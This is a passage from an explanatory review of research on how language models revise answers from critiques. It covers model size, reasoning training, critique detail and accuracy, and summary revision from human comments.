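Lee and colleagues then gave two models the full checklist without telling them which items they had failed. Comparing these results with the main results shows how much each kind of information helped.

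| What the model received before revising | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only an invitation to improve | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| The full checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| The items its last answer had failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

The checklist alone raised both scores by about 44 points, and naming the failed items added roughly another 20. The weaker model gained as much from the information as the stronger one but still left 30% of the problems unsolved. Part of the last increase may instead have occurred because the models could stop early in the first two conditions but not in the third.

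In the partially guided test, the critiques covered only half of each checklist. The models corrected the faults the critiques mentioned but struggled with the others. A near-perfect score under full guidance is therefore evidence that a model can carry out explicit requests, not that a critique of one fault will lead it to find the rest.

### Does a larger model revise better?

RefineBench includes Meta's Llama 3.1 models and a group of Alibaba's Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the written reasoning of its own model, DeepSeek-R1. Within each group, the models differ mainly in size.

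| Parameters | Llama 3.1 | Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 billion | 1.8% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 20.9% | – |
| 7 to 8 billion | 30.1% | 44.8% |
| 14 billion | – | 53.2% |
| 32 billion | – | 57.6% |
| 70 billion | 69.7% | – |
| 405 billion | 64.9% | – |

Increasing model size helped a lot among the smaller models and much less among the larger ones. Llama's score more than doubled between 8 and 70 billion parameters, then fell by 4.8 points at 405 billion. That drop is a little over twice its standard error, so it may be partly chance, but there is no sign that the extra parameters helped.

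These scores include problems that a model solved on its first attempt, before it saw any critique. Leaving those out hardly changes the comparison. If we assume that no model changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the 8-billion-parameter model fixed 29% of its initial failures, the 70-billion model 68% and the 405-billion model 63%.

Many checklist items require a correct derivation or a particular legal rule, so a small model may score low because it lacks that knowledge. Deleting a word requires no such knowledge, so the GPT-3 experiment is a purer test of whether a model can follow a critique, but it is also far narrower.

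Two papers from 2026 also found an advantage for larger models. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three sizes of Google's Gemini 2.5 on applied mathematics, abstract puzzles, competitive programming and a mix of other reasoning tasks. After each wrong answer, a second model acted as a teacher. It could see the reference solution or a set of hidden software tests, and was meant to give a hint without revealing the answer. An automatic check suggested that it revealed the solution in 0.3% of cases.

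The larger Gemini models tended to do better than the smaller ones, but every model left many problems unsolved even after several hints. These results are weaker than the near-perfect scores on RefineBench, likely partly because a hint points towards an error and leaves the model to work out the correction, whereas RefineBench's requests describe what the finished answer must contain. Klissarov and colleagues also counted a problem as solved once any attempt succeeded, so some of the improvement over successive turns may come from extra attempts.

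The other paper, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), used logic puzzles and Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. The model revised each solution after a verifier commented on it. The researchers trained the models on these exchanges and found that the 12-billion-parameter model came relatively close to the results of training with an ideal verifier. They suggest this was because it was better at revising its own solutions. They did not isolate that explanation, so the result is only weak evidence that size helps a model act on critiques.

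### Instruction tuning and preference training

In the GPT-3 experiment, instruction tuning showed no benefit for following critiques, even though a request in a critique is a kind of instruction. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned model scored 2.7 points lower than the original, but each score had a standard error of 1.3 points, so the difference could be chance. The format may have hidden an advantage of instruction tuning, because models had to continue a half-finished text, which the original GPT-3 was trained to do.

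*MINT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported a more negative result from a broader test of 20 models on 586 problems in reasoning, programming and simulated household tasks. The models could run Python code and had up to five turns per problem. In one condition, a simulated user told the model only that its answer was wrong. In the other, GPT-4 also commented on the model's work. These comments raised success rates by 2 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model.

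The set included several models both before and after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most did worse after the training.

| Model and additional training | Change in success without written comments | Change in success with written comments |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLLaMA 34B, instruction tuning | −11.1 points | −15.4 points |
| LLaMA 2 70B, reinforcement learning from human feedback | −8.5 points | −8.7 points |

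These drops could come from the models becoming worse at the tasks themselves, which would lower the scores in both columns. The difference between the columns is a better measure of how much a model uses comments. The tuned version of CodeLLaMA gained 4.3 points less from comments than the original, so it did make less use of them. For LLaMA 2, the gains of the two versions differed by only 0.2 points. Preference training made that model worse at the tasks but barely changed how much it gained from comments.

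Even the CodeLLaMA result may have another explanation. Wang and colleagues report that its tuned version sometimes failed to write its output in a format their software could read. A model that ignores formatting instructions will score badly even if it understands a comment and finds the right solution.

Instruction tuning improved two other models, Vicuna 7B and Lemur 70B. Without written comments, Lemur solved 26.3% of the problems before tuning and 37.0% after. The researchers suspect that the improvement came from the training examples, which included multi-turn conversations between people and ChatGPT. If they are right, whether instruction tuning helps depends largely on whether its examples show a model responding to follow-up messages.

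These results are now mainly of historical interest because all the models date from 2023 or earlier, and developers have since changed their training methods. Lee and colleagues did not compare models before and after instruction tuning, so RefineBench can't isolate its effect. It does show that instruction-tuned models can use critiques well, since GPT-4.1 reached 95.5% and one instruction-tuned Qwen model 89.5%.

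### Reasoning training

Since late 2024, developers have sold models that write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They train these reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. During this training, the models often learn to check and correct their own steps, so one might expect them to revise well.

RefineBench gives mixed evidence on this. The last column of the table below is a calculation from the published scores. If *P* is the percentage of problems solved and *A* is the average percentage of checklist items met, then the answers that fell short met on average

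100 × (*A* − *P*) / (100 − *P*)

percent of their items.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Problems solved | Items met by answers that fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 70.5% | 59% |
| o1 | Yes | 90.9% | 41% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 89.5% | 66% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 77.5% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 69.7% | 51% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | Yes | 59.3% | 43% |
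| GPT-5 | Yes | 79.0% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 94.7% | 70% |

OpenAI's o1 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4o, but the two may differ in more than their reasoning training. The Qwen models are better matched because they are the same size and from the same release, and the reasoning model scored 12 points lower. The Llama reasoning model also scored lower than its counterpart, though the two may not share the same starting version. GPT-5 scored well below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model without reasoning training.

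#### Could the models have run out of space?

Lee and colleagues limited every response to 10,000 tokens (word fragments). A reasoning model may use thousands of tokens on intermediate steps, and if it reaches the limit before it finishes, the grader receives an incomplete answer or none. The researchers acknowledge that a different limit might change their results.

The last column of the table fits this explanation. GPT-4o's imperfect answers still met 59% of the checklist on average, as one would expect from nearly complete answers with a few faults. GPT-5's imperfect answers met only 10%. A model that solves 79% of the problems perfectly would be unlikely to do so badly on the rest unless many of those answers were missing or cut off.

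GPT-5 showed the same pattern in its first answers, before it had received any critique, so the pattern probably didn't arise just because GPT-5 returned only the passages it had changed and lost credit for the rest. In those first answers, it solved 27.5% of the problems, more than any model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, but met only 53.4% of checklist items overall. GPT-4.1 met 67.9% of the items despite solving only 23.4% of the problems.

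If cut-off answers met no items and the other unsuccessful answers met 60%, about the same as GPT-4o's, cut-off answers would account for about 17 of the 21 points that GPT-5 lost and about 15 of the 22 that the Qwen reasoning model lost. Among complete answers, GPT-5 would have solved about 96% and the Qwen model about 91%, slightly more than its instruction-tuned counterpart. The problems that need the longest reasoning are probably also the hardest, so these rates overstate both models' ability. Checking the estimate would require counting the responses that reached the limit.

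The token limit explains the Llama pair's results less well. The reasoning model's unsuccessful answers met 43% of the items, not far below the other model's 51%. Imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning may have made that model worse at revising. So the token limit could account for the Qwen result and GPT-5's low score, but probably not for every case in which a reasoning model did worse.

Klissarov and colleagues give a further reason to doubt GPT-5's ranking on RefineBench. In their tests, GPT-5 consistently did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when given a teacher's hints, whereas RefineBench ranks the two models the other way round. GPT-5 did better even on the applied mathematics problems, where the two models had almost the same success rate on the first attempt.

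#### When reasoning helps

Reasoning models have a clearer advantage when the feedback shows that an output failed but not why. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) compared four models that revised Python and Java programs after receiving the results of running them. The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, kept improving their programs over several rounds, while the non-reasoning models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, often stopped after one or two.

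An error message or a failed test shows that something is wrong, but the reviser often has to reason out the cause. A written critique may already contain the diagnosis, leaving the reviser less to work out. This would explain why an instruction-tuned model such as GPT-4.1 can do so well on RefineBench, though no experiment here varied the amount of diagnosis while holding the models and tasks fixed.

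Reasoning training also did little for revision without a critique. Over five answers, the Qwen reasoning model gained 1.4 points and its instruction-tuned counterpart lost 1.6. GPT-4o lost 1.4 points and o1 lost 0.2. When Lee and colleagues also let Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer, its scores rose overall but still changed little from one answer to the next, so the extra reasoning mostly improved its answers rather than its ability to revise them.

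A more direct experiment separates skill at solving problems from skill at using hints. Klissarov and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, already a reasoning model, more reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. One version had a single attempt at each training problem. Another practised with a teacher's hints after wrong answers. They then tested both versions with hints on three other kinds of problem.

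| Test with a teacher's hints | Original model | Trained on single attempts | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Linguistic puzzles | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

Training on single attempts made almost no difference, while practice with hints improved all three scores. In a similar experiment, the researchers trained Gemma 3 12B, a model without built-in reasoning, on mathematics. Both kinds of training improved its first answers by about the same amount, but the version that had practised with hints gained a larger lead with each additional hint. So more reinforcement learning on problems doesn't automatically teach a model to use feedback on a failed attempt.

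A model can use its reasoning to defend a draft as well as to correct it, as the original Gemini 2.5 Flash did on a differential equation. The teacher correctly told it that its mistake was probably assuming that the solution stayed small. The model considered the point in its reasoning, decided to keep its answer, and repeated it exactly. After a more detailed hint, it repeated the answer again without any reasoning.

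### How far the size claim still holds

Models no longer need about 175 billion parameters to act on critiques. Qwen3-30B Instruct, which has about 30 billion parameters and uses only about 3 billion of them for any given token, solved 89.5% of RefineBench's problems under guidance. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, solved 73.5%, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, solved 64.9%. Above roughly 30 billion parameters, a model's family predicts its score better than its size does.

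On difficult problems, models with fewer than ten billion parameters usually failed to produce a complete answer even after four explicit critiques. The best of them on RefineBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, solved 44.8%. Some of these failures probably reflect a lack of knowledge or problem-solving skill. When a task requires neither, a small model can beat a larger one. In Jiang and colleagues' word-count test, Llama 3.1 8B outscored Qwen3 32B.

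Training can also make up for a difference in size. After practising with hints, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Klissarov and colleagues describe as about ten times larger, on difficult applied mathematics. Both models had help from a teacher that had the answer, so this is evidence about using good feedback. A less informed critic might not narrow the gap as much.

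## What makes a critique usable: detail, location, correctness and source

How well a model revises also depends on how much of the correction the critic has already worked out. If the critique says only "this is wrong", the model has to find the error and work out how to fix it, whereas a critique that supplies the corrected sentence leaves it little to do beyond inserting the sentence. More detail usually helps, but on some puzzles it helps little more than telling the model to try again, and it gives the critic more chances to make a mistake.

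### A ladder of critiques

Suppose a jacket costs £80. A shop cuts the price by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price at the till. Asked what the customer pays, a model writes this draft:

1. The first discount is 25% of £80, which is £20, so the reduced price is £60.
2. The second discount is 10% of £80, which is £8.
3. The customer pays £60 − £8 = £52.

The correct answer is £54, because the second discount should be 10% of £60. A critic could respond with any of the following.

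| What the critic gives | Critique | What the reviser still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "The answer is wrong." | Find the faulty step, understand the fault, correct it and redo the rest |
| Location | "The mistake is in step 2." | Work out what is wrong with step 2, correct it and redo step 3 |
| Diagnosis | "Step 2 applies the second discount to the original price." | Choose the right price and redo steps 2 and 3 |
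| Fix | "In step 2, take 10% of £60." | Redo the arithmetic |
| Answer | "The customer pays £54." | Nothing, if only the final number counts; otherwise, find the reasoning that leads to it |

A critique that gives only the correct answer doesn't show where the draft went wrong, so it isn't simply a more detailed version of one that gives the fix. A reviser told only that the answer is £54 could change the last line and leave the mistake in step 2.

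Whether a critique still tests revision depends on what the grader checks. If the grader checks only the final number, £54, a critique that contains that number tests copying. One way to tell is to ask whether a model could produce everything the grader looks for from the critique alone, without the task or the draft. By that standard, a critique that gives the fix but not the final number still tests a little arithmetic. In prose, the fix is often the whole request, as in "say that he owes £900", so the test is whether the reviser adds that amount and leaves everything else alone.

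Location matters more as solutions get longer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, describe this with a simple search problem. A solution has *L* steps, and the model has *S* options at each step. The number of attempts it may need grows roughly as follows:

- with only a verdict on each complete solution, *S*ᴸ
- with the location of the first wrong step, *S* × *L*
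- with the location and the correct version of that step, *L*

For five steps with ten options each, that means 100,000, 50 and 5. A model that knows the first wrong step can keep everything before it and try other options at that point, whereas a bare verdict gives it no reason to keep any step. The calculation assumes a critic who is always right and comments after every attempt. It also assumes the model guesses blindly, so it explains why location can help but doesn't predict how much.

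### Evidence that detail helps

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had a model write a draft, criticize it and revise it, for up to four rounds. They prompted the model to write critiques that were specific, identifying particular phrases to change, and actionable, proposing a concrete change. For a slow program that added the numbers from 1 to *N* in a loop, the critique identified the loop as the cause and proposed the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2. The researchers also tested generic critiques, such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and revision without a critique.

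| Task | Specific critique | Generic critique | No critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making programs faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The first row gives the percentage of programs improved, and the other two rows come from preference judgements. Specific critiques did best on every task, but on two of the three they beat generic ones by less than three points. For acronyms, having any critique mattered more than having a specific one. The same model wrote the critiques and the revisions, so a specific critique contained nothing that the model couldn't have worked out while revising. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of spelling out a problem before fixing it. A specific comment from someone who knows more than the reviser could help much more.

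#### Knowing where the error is

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, tested how much an error's location helps on its own. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first wrong step for four tasks, and a largely automatic procedure did so for the fifth.

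The researchers then kept the steps before the error and had PaLM 2 rewrite the faulty step, allowing up to eight tries to get a different one, and complete the solution from there. The model received no written comment and no notice that it had made a mistake, so the experiment measures only the benefit of restarting in the right place. For comparison, the researchers also restarted the solutions from a random step.

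| Task | Wrong answers corrected, restarting at the error | Wrong answers corrected, restarting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Completing bracket sequences | 18.1% | 5.2% |

Models corrected 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers when given the true location of the error as when given a random one. Even with the true location, more than half of the wrong answers on every task stayed wrong, including 82% of those in arithmetic. The paper's full title therefore somewhat overstates the result when it claims that models can correct errors once they have the location.

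Restarting also turned some right answers into wrong ones, even with the true location of the mistake, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. Tyen and colleagues calculate that restarting on the shuffled objects task would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6%, but lower an initial accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The sample included only 45 right answers for this task, so the size of that loss is uncertain.

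#### Knowing what the error is

Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of written critique. Their reviser was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. It still failed all four attempts at about 29% of its training questions, and the researchers used these failures for the test.

| Critique | Successful revisions | Questions corrected |
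|---|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| The same verdict, plus the true answer | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| A step-by-step analysis of the solution | 36.5% | 55.4% |

The model also got another try after the bare verdict, so extra attempts can't explain the large advantage of the step-by-step analysis. Some of that advantage may still come from copying, because a model that critiques a solution step by step may include the corrected calculation in its analysis. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the reviser gained from the diagnosis and how much from the fix.

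Giving the model the true answer made no difference, which is surprising because it could have copied the answer into the last line. Perhaps the model kept its own derivation despite the number it received, or attempted a new derivation and failed. Either way, the result supports treating the answer as a different kind of help from a diagnosis.

### When the content of a critique adds little

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems from each of four tasks:

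- Game of 24, in which the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- Graph colouring, in which it assigns colours to a set of points so that no two connected points match.
- Blocksworld, in which it plans a series of moves to rearrange blocks.
- Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same logic as Blocksworld but uses unrelated words for the actions and conditions, so that one must, for instance, establish "pain" before one can "succumb".

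Each task had a sound verifier, a program that accepts every correct solution and rejects every incorrect one. Depending on the condition, the verifier responded to a failed attempt by reporting only that the solution was wrong, by also giving the first error, or by listing all the errors. GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds and could see its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. In another condition, the researchers gave GPT-4 only the original problem each time and used the verifier just to pick out a correct solution.

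| Task | One attempt | "Wrong" | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

In three of the four tasks, detail made almost no difference. With 100 problems per task, gaps of a few points could easily be chance. Fresh attempts did about as well as critiques, and they used fewer tokens because the prompt didn't grow with each failure. At 25 attempts, they scored highest in every task except Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier to choose among them.

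That conclusion doesn't fit the Blocksworld results. Naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, far more than chance would explain, and 15 points above even the rate from 25 fresh attempts. The researchers nevertheless describe the differences between the three levels of feedback as very small.

Perhaps the most useful result in the table is that the verifier's information helped GPT-4 only in the version of Blocksworld about blocks, even though it was logically equivalent in the renamed version. A precise critique is of little use to a model that can't reason about the things it refers to, and GPT-4 may have lacked that skill here, since it was much worse at the renamed version to begin with.

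### Which tasks reward a detailed critique

A critique helps most when the model is unlikely to succeed without it. GPT-4 solved 5% of the Game of 24 problems on its first attempt, but 42% within 25 attempts. Zhang and colleagues selected questions that their model had already failed four times, so one more unguided try was unlikely to work.

A critique's usefulness also depends on how much of the draft is worth keeping. If an expression in Game of 24 comes to 12, the verifier's report of that value doesn't show which operation to change, and the right expression may have nothing in common with the draft. A plan for moving blocks may be sound up to one impossible move. The tenant's summary needed two small changes, and rewriting it from scratch would have risked losing its good parts. Graph colouring falls in between, because an error involves just two points, but recolouring one of them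 can create a new clash elsewhere.

Fresh attempts are much less useful when there is no way to identify the correct one. Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 answer each problem 15 times and took the most common answer without consulting the verifier. That answer was correct 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% of the time on the four tasks, about the same as a single attempt. Most writing has no sound verifier. Madaan and colleagues compared refined outputs with sets of four fresh outputs from ChatGPT, and people still preferred the refined version to all four.

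However, detailed critiques don't always work better than fresh attempts. In Yen and colleagues' experiment on document reasoning, written critiques beat fresh attempts only when the critic knew the grading criteria. A critic who doesn't know the criteria can write at length about the wrong things.

### How critiques go wrong

Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed revisions of programs and maths solutions to find the cause of each failure. The critique put the error in the wrong place in about 12 cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in about 21. The reviser mishandled a good critique in only about two. That number is low partly because the model was revising from its own critiques, and a model is unlikely to propose changes that it can't make. A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, often repeated its draft or made up a conversation even when the researchers supplied the feedback.

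A reviser can sometimes fix a problem even when the critique is partly wrong. This happened in a third of the 35 successful revisions that the researchers also read.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe faulty critiques more systematically in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*. They divide a critique into units, one for each flaw. Each unit gives the flaw's location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion that the draft violates and the severity of the violation. GPT-4 then labels each unit as correct or assigns it to one of six error categories. Human annotators set the categories and rated the seriousness of each from 1 to 5.

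The examples below refer to the school's letter about the museum trip. The draft gave the price but left out the packed lunch, the payment deadline, the consent form and the refund policy.

| Error in the critique | Seriousness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It criticizes something that is fine | 5 | "The letter doesn't give the price." |
| It describes a flaw inaccurately | 4 | "The payment deadline is too early." |
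| It suggests a change that is unreasonable or adds an error | 4 | "Tell parents that the museum will provide lunch." |
| It assigns the flaw to the wrong criterion | 2 | "Without the consent form, the tone is unfriendly." |
| It misjudges how serious the flaw is | 1 | "The consent form is missing, but that hardly matters." |
| It makes a reasonable suggestion that doesn't help | 1 | "Put the phone number before the return time." |

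A rating of 1 may be too low for the unhelpful suggestion if the critique is going to a reviser. Nothing in the suggestion is false, so a faithful reviser has no reason to reject it. Following it doesn't improve the letter, and each extra edit could make something worse.

The categories apply only to comments the critic makes, so they don't capture what the critic misses. Lan and colleagues add up the ratings of the errors in a critique and treat a lower total as better. By that measure, a critic who made one safe remark about the letter and overlooked the missing consent form would score better than a critic who found all four omissions but misjudged the seriousness of one.

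Because the labels were unreliable, Lan and colleagues also judged critiques by the revisions they led to. Four small models each revised a draft eight times from each critique, and another model scored the 32 revisions. When two critiques of the same draft had clearly different label totals, the researchers trained a critic model on the pair only if the critique with the better total also led to better revisions. Without this check, the trained critic's critiques scored 4.84 out of 10 instead of 6.07, so GPT-4's labels alone were evidently a poor guide to which critiques would help a reviser.

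### Who writes the critique

The source of a critique affects its usefulness mainly through the critic's knowledge. Stechly and colleagues also had GPT-4 criticize its own solutions in place of the verifier. In graph colouring, its success rate fell from 16% with a single attempt to 2% with self-critique. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so it kept revising solutions that were already right. Its critiques cited connections that didn't exist. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated correctly that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

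In Blocksworld, again the exception, GPT-4's critiques of its own plans raised its success rate from 40% to 55%, but the verifier's critiques raised it to 87%. An earlier study of planning with GPT-4, *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), likewise found that the model produced worse plans with its own critiques than with an external verifier's.

One problem is that models are bad at locating errors. In Tyen and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 was the best of five models at identifying the first wrong step, but it was right for only 53% of solutions. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed with each other almost perfectly. Tyen and colleagues also simulated critics of varying accuracy. For most tasks, restarting helped more than it hurt once the critic was right about 60 to 70% of the time, which is more often than GPT-4 was.

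*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggled to find the error in a student's solution even when they had a reference solution. A mistake can be hard to find by comparison because a student may follow a valid route that differs from the reference, so the critic has to tell unusual steps from wrong ones.

Extra information helps somewhat on more varied tasks. Lan and colleagues had four small models criticize and revise 1,280 drafts, then scored the results with a reward model, which gives each text a numerical score. The drafts averaged −0.11. Revisions averaged −0.005 when the models had no extra information and 0.085 when they had a task description and a reference answer. Most of the added benefit came from the reference answer. These gains are small compared with the gap of about 2.1 points between typical low-quality and medium-quality answers in the same project.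 The models may also have used the reference answer directly while revising, so better critiques may not account for all of the benefit.

Human critics know their own preferences, which a model critic has to guess, but their critiques are expensive. Lan and colleagues put the cost of one at about $8, compared with about $0.29 for each critique they produced with several models. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) argues that revision often works because the model receives the error, its location and an explanation, but that such detailed feedback is rarely available in practice.

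None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the source. In Stechly and colleagues' experiment, the verifier's critiques were more accurate than GPT-4's, so accuracy alone could explain the difference in results. A cleaner experiment would give the same reviser identical critiques and change only the stated author.

### How to write a usable critique

For the jacket problem, a good critique might read: "Step 2 takes 10% of the original £80, but the till discount applies to the reduced price. Redo the calculation from there." This locates and explains the error but leaves the fix to the reviser.

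1. Decide whether the draft needs a critique. If a program can recognize a correct answer and the model sometimes finds one, try fresh attempts first. They matched detailed critiques in three of Stechly and colleagues' four tasks.
2. Write down what the output must satisfy before looking for faults. Knowing the grading criteria is what made the critiques in Yen and colleagues' experiment worth more than a fresh attempt.
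3. Check that each fault is real. Lan and colleagues' annotators rated criticism of a sound passage as the most serious error, and GPT-4's false alarms ruined its graph colouring.
4. Point to the exact place. In a chain of reasoning, start with the first error, since later ones may follow from it. Restarting there corrected far more of PaLM 2's answers than restarting at random, and listing every error for GPT-4 worked no better than naming the first.
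5. Explain what is wrong in terms the reviser can work with. A step-by-step analysis rescued more than half of the questions that Zhang and colleagues' model had repeatedly failed, while the correct answer alone added nothing to a bare verdict.
6. Suggest a fix only after checking that it works. Unsuitable fixes accounted for about 21 of the 35 failed revisions that Madaan and colleagues examined.
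7. Delete any suggestion that wouldn't make the output better, even if it is reasonable. Lan and colleagues count such suggestions as errors, and a faithful reviser will carry them out.

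## Revising summaries and other prose from human comments

A program can check a numerical answer, but people have to judge whether a revised summary is good enough, and they often disagree about whether the draft had a fault at all. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) had three annotators check each of 100 news summaries for claims that the article didn't support. Their agreement on whether a summary contained any such error was only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

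A few requests about prose, such as a word limit, can be checked definitively, unlike a comment such as "this is confusing", so a model can keep revising until it meets them. When Jiang and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of revision, several models were still reaching exact lengths for the first time in the later rounds. On requests about particular words, most of the improvement came early.

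In prose, the reviser can also remove an error by being vaguer, which is easier than correcting it. Suppose the tenant's summary stated that her flatmate owes £1,200, and the critic objected that the sum is wrong. The reviser could look up the right sum and write "owes £900", or it could write "owes rent". Both revisions remove the error, but the second tells the reader less.

### Comments on Reddit summaries

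Scheurer and colleagues tested revision on summaries of Reddit posts. An instruction-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters wrote the drafts, because smaller models had almost never managed to delete specified words from a sentence. For each draft, an annotator described the most important shortcoming in their own words and wrote an ideal summary. Of the comments on the training drafts, 77% concerned missing information, 16% inaccuracy and 5% coherence. Annotators reported that 92% of their comments covered every important shortcoming.

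The same model then wrote five revisions using the post, the draft and the comment, and picked the one that seemed to incorporate the comment best. On a separate set of 500 posts, crowd workers judged whether each text addressed the comment's main point. Evaluators also ranked the texts by quality, and a tie with the draft counted as half a win.

| Text | Dealt with the comment's main point | Beat the draft |
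|---|---|---|
| Revision without the comment | 30.8% | 59.4% |
| Revision with the comment, chosen at random from five | 49.6% | 63.9% |
| Revision with the comment, chosen by the model | 57.4% | 69.1% |
| Annotator's ideal summary | 74.0% | 83.2% |

The comment clearly helped the model fix the fault, but it accounts for only about 19 of the 49.6 points in the second row, because the model fixed the fault in nearly a third of cases without seeing the comment.

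The effect on quality was smaller. The comment raised the share of revisions that beat the draft from 59.4% to 63.9%, but each figure has a standard error of about two points, so some of that gain may be chance. Having the model choose among five revisions raised the share to 69.1%. The researchers didn't select among revisions written without the comment, so the total gain combines the benefit of the comment with the benefit of choosing from five attempts.

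The last row gives a rough ceiling for these scores. The annotator who wrote the comment also wrote the ideal summary, yet crowd workers found the main point in only 74% of these summaries. Either some annotators overlooked the fault they had just named, or the crowd workers misjudged some texts. 74% is therefore a fairer benchmark than 100% for the model's 57.4%.

A length limit may also have lowered the model's score. The researchers cut off every summary at 48 tokens and deleted any unfinished sentence at the end. Since most comments were about missing information, this may have removed some of the sentences the model added in response.

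### Choosing among several revisions

The model picked the revision with the highest average probability of "yes" across five questions, such as whether the new text incorporated the comment. Scheurer and colleagues compared this method with several others by asking people how often each method's choice was better than a random revision.

| Selector | Win rate against a random choice |
|---|---|
| Longest revision | 65.0% |
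| A model trained on 5,000 human comparisons of summaries | 63.3% |
| The model's answers to five questions | 56.0% |
| Similarity between revision and comment | 48.3% |

Chance would give 50%, and each figure has a standard error of about three points. If the random pick came from the same five candidates, it would match the selector's choice one time in five and produce a tie, so even a perfect selector could reach only about 90%. The model scored 56.0% at judging its own revisions, somewhat better than chance. Its score also depended on the wording of the question, ranging from 50.0% to 58.0% when each of the five questions was used alone.

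The similarity selector had worked well in Scheurer and colleagues' 2022 study. It suits comments that describe what the summary should contain, and the researchers had written the comments themselves, taking care to state how to improve the summary. In 2023 many annotators wrote the comments without that rule, and Scheurer and colleagues think this variety is why the method failed.

In the housing example, the critic asked the reviser to leave out that the landlord was rude. A revision that still mentions the rudeness shares that topic with the comment, so a similarity measure could score it higher than a revision that leaves the rudeness out as requested.

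Choosing the longest revision worked because most drafts were too short. They averaged 29 tokens, while the annotators' ideal summaries averaged 41, so extra length usually meant extra information. The rule would fail when a critic wants something cut. The longest of the four revisions of the housing summary is the one that ignored the critique.

Neither of the two best selectors used the comment. They could still win because the evaluators judged the quality of the summaries, not whether the summaries followed the comments. Such a selector might be reasonable for choosing good summaries, but choosing faithful revisions requires one that uses the comment.

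The selector probably also passed over many revisions that had followed the comment. If each of the five revisions independently had a 49.6% chance of following it, at least one would do so about 97% of the time. But revisions of the same draft tend to succeed or fail together, because some comments are harder to act on than others. The true rate is therefore below 97%, though it may still be well above 57.4%.

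### An early test of critiques and model size

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested how well models revise summaries using their own critiques. They trained five models of increasing capability on human examples of summaries, critiques and revisions. Each model then summarized one aspect of a passage, critiqued its summary and revised it. For comparison, it also revised the summary without a critique.

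Both kinds of revision improved the larger models' summaries and had little or no effect on those of the smaller models. In this test, a model could keep its original summary if it judged the revision more flawed. Without that option, the smaller models did exceptionally badly when they revised from critiques, so their summaries seemed stable partly because the models didn't use their revisions.

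Even for the larger models, revisions from critiques beat revisions without them only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. That takes extra computation. Using the computation to write eight revisions without a critique and keep the best appeared to work at least as well, though the results were noisy. The models predate ChatGPT, so the experiment is mainly useful today as an early example of a fair comparison.

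### Correcting factual errors from instructions

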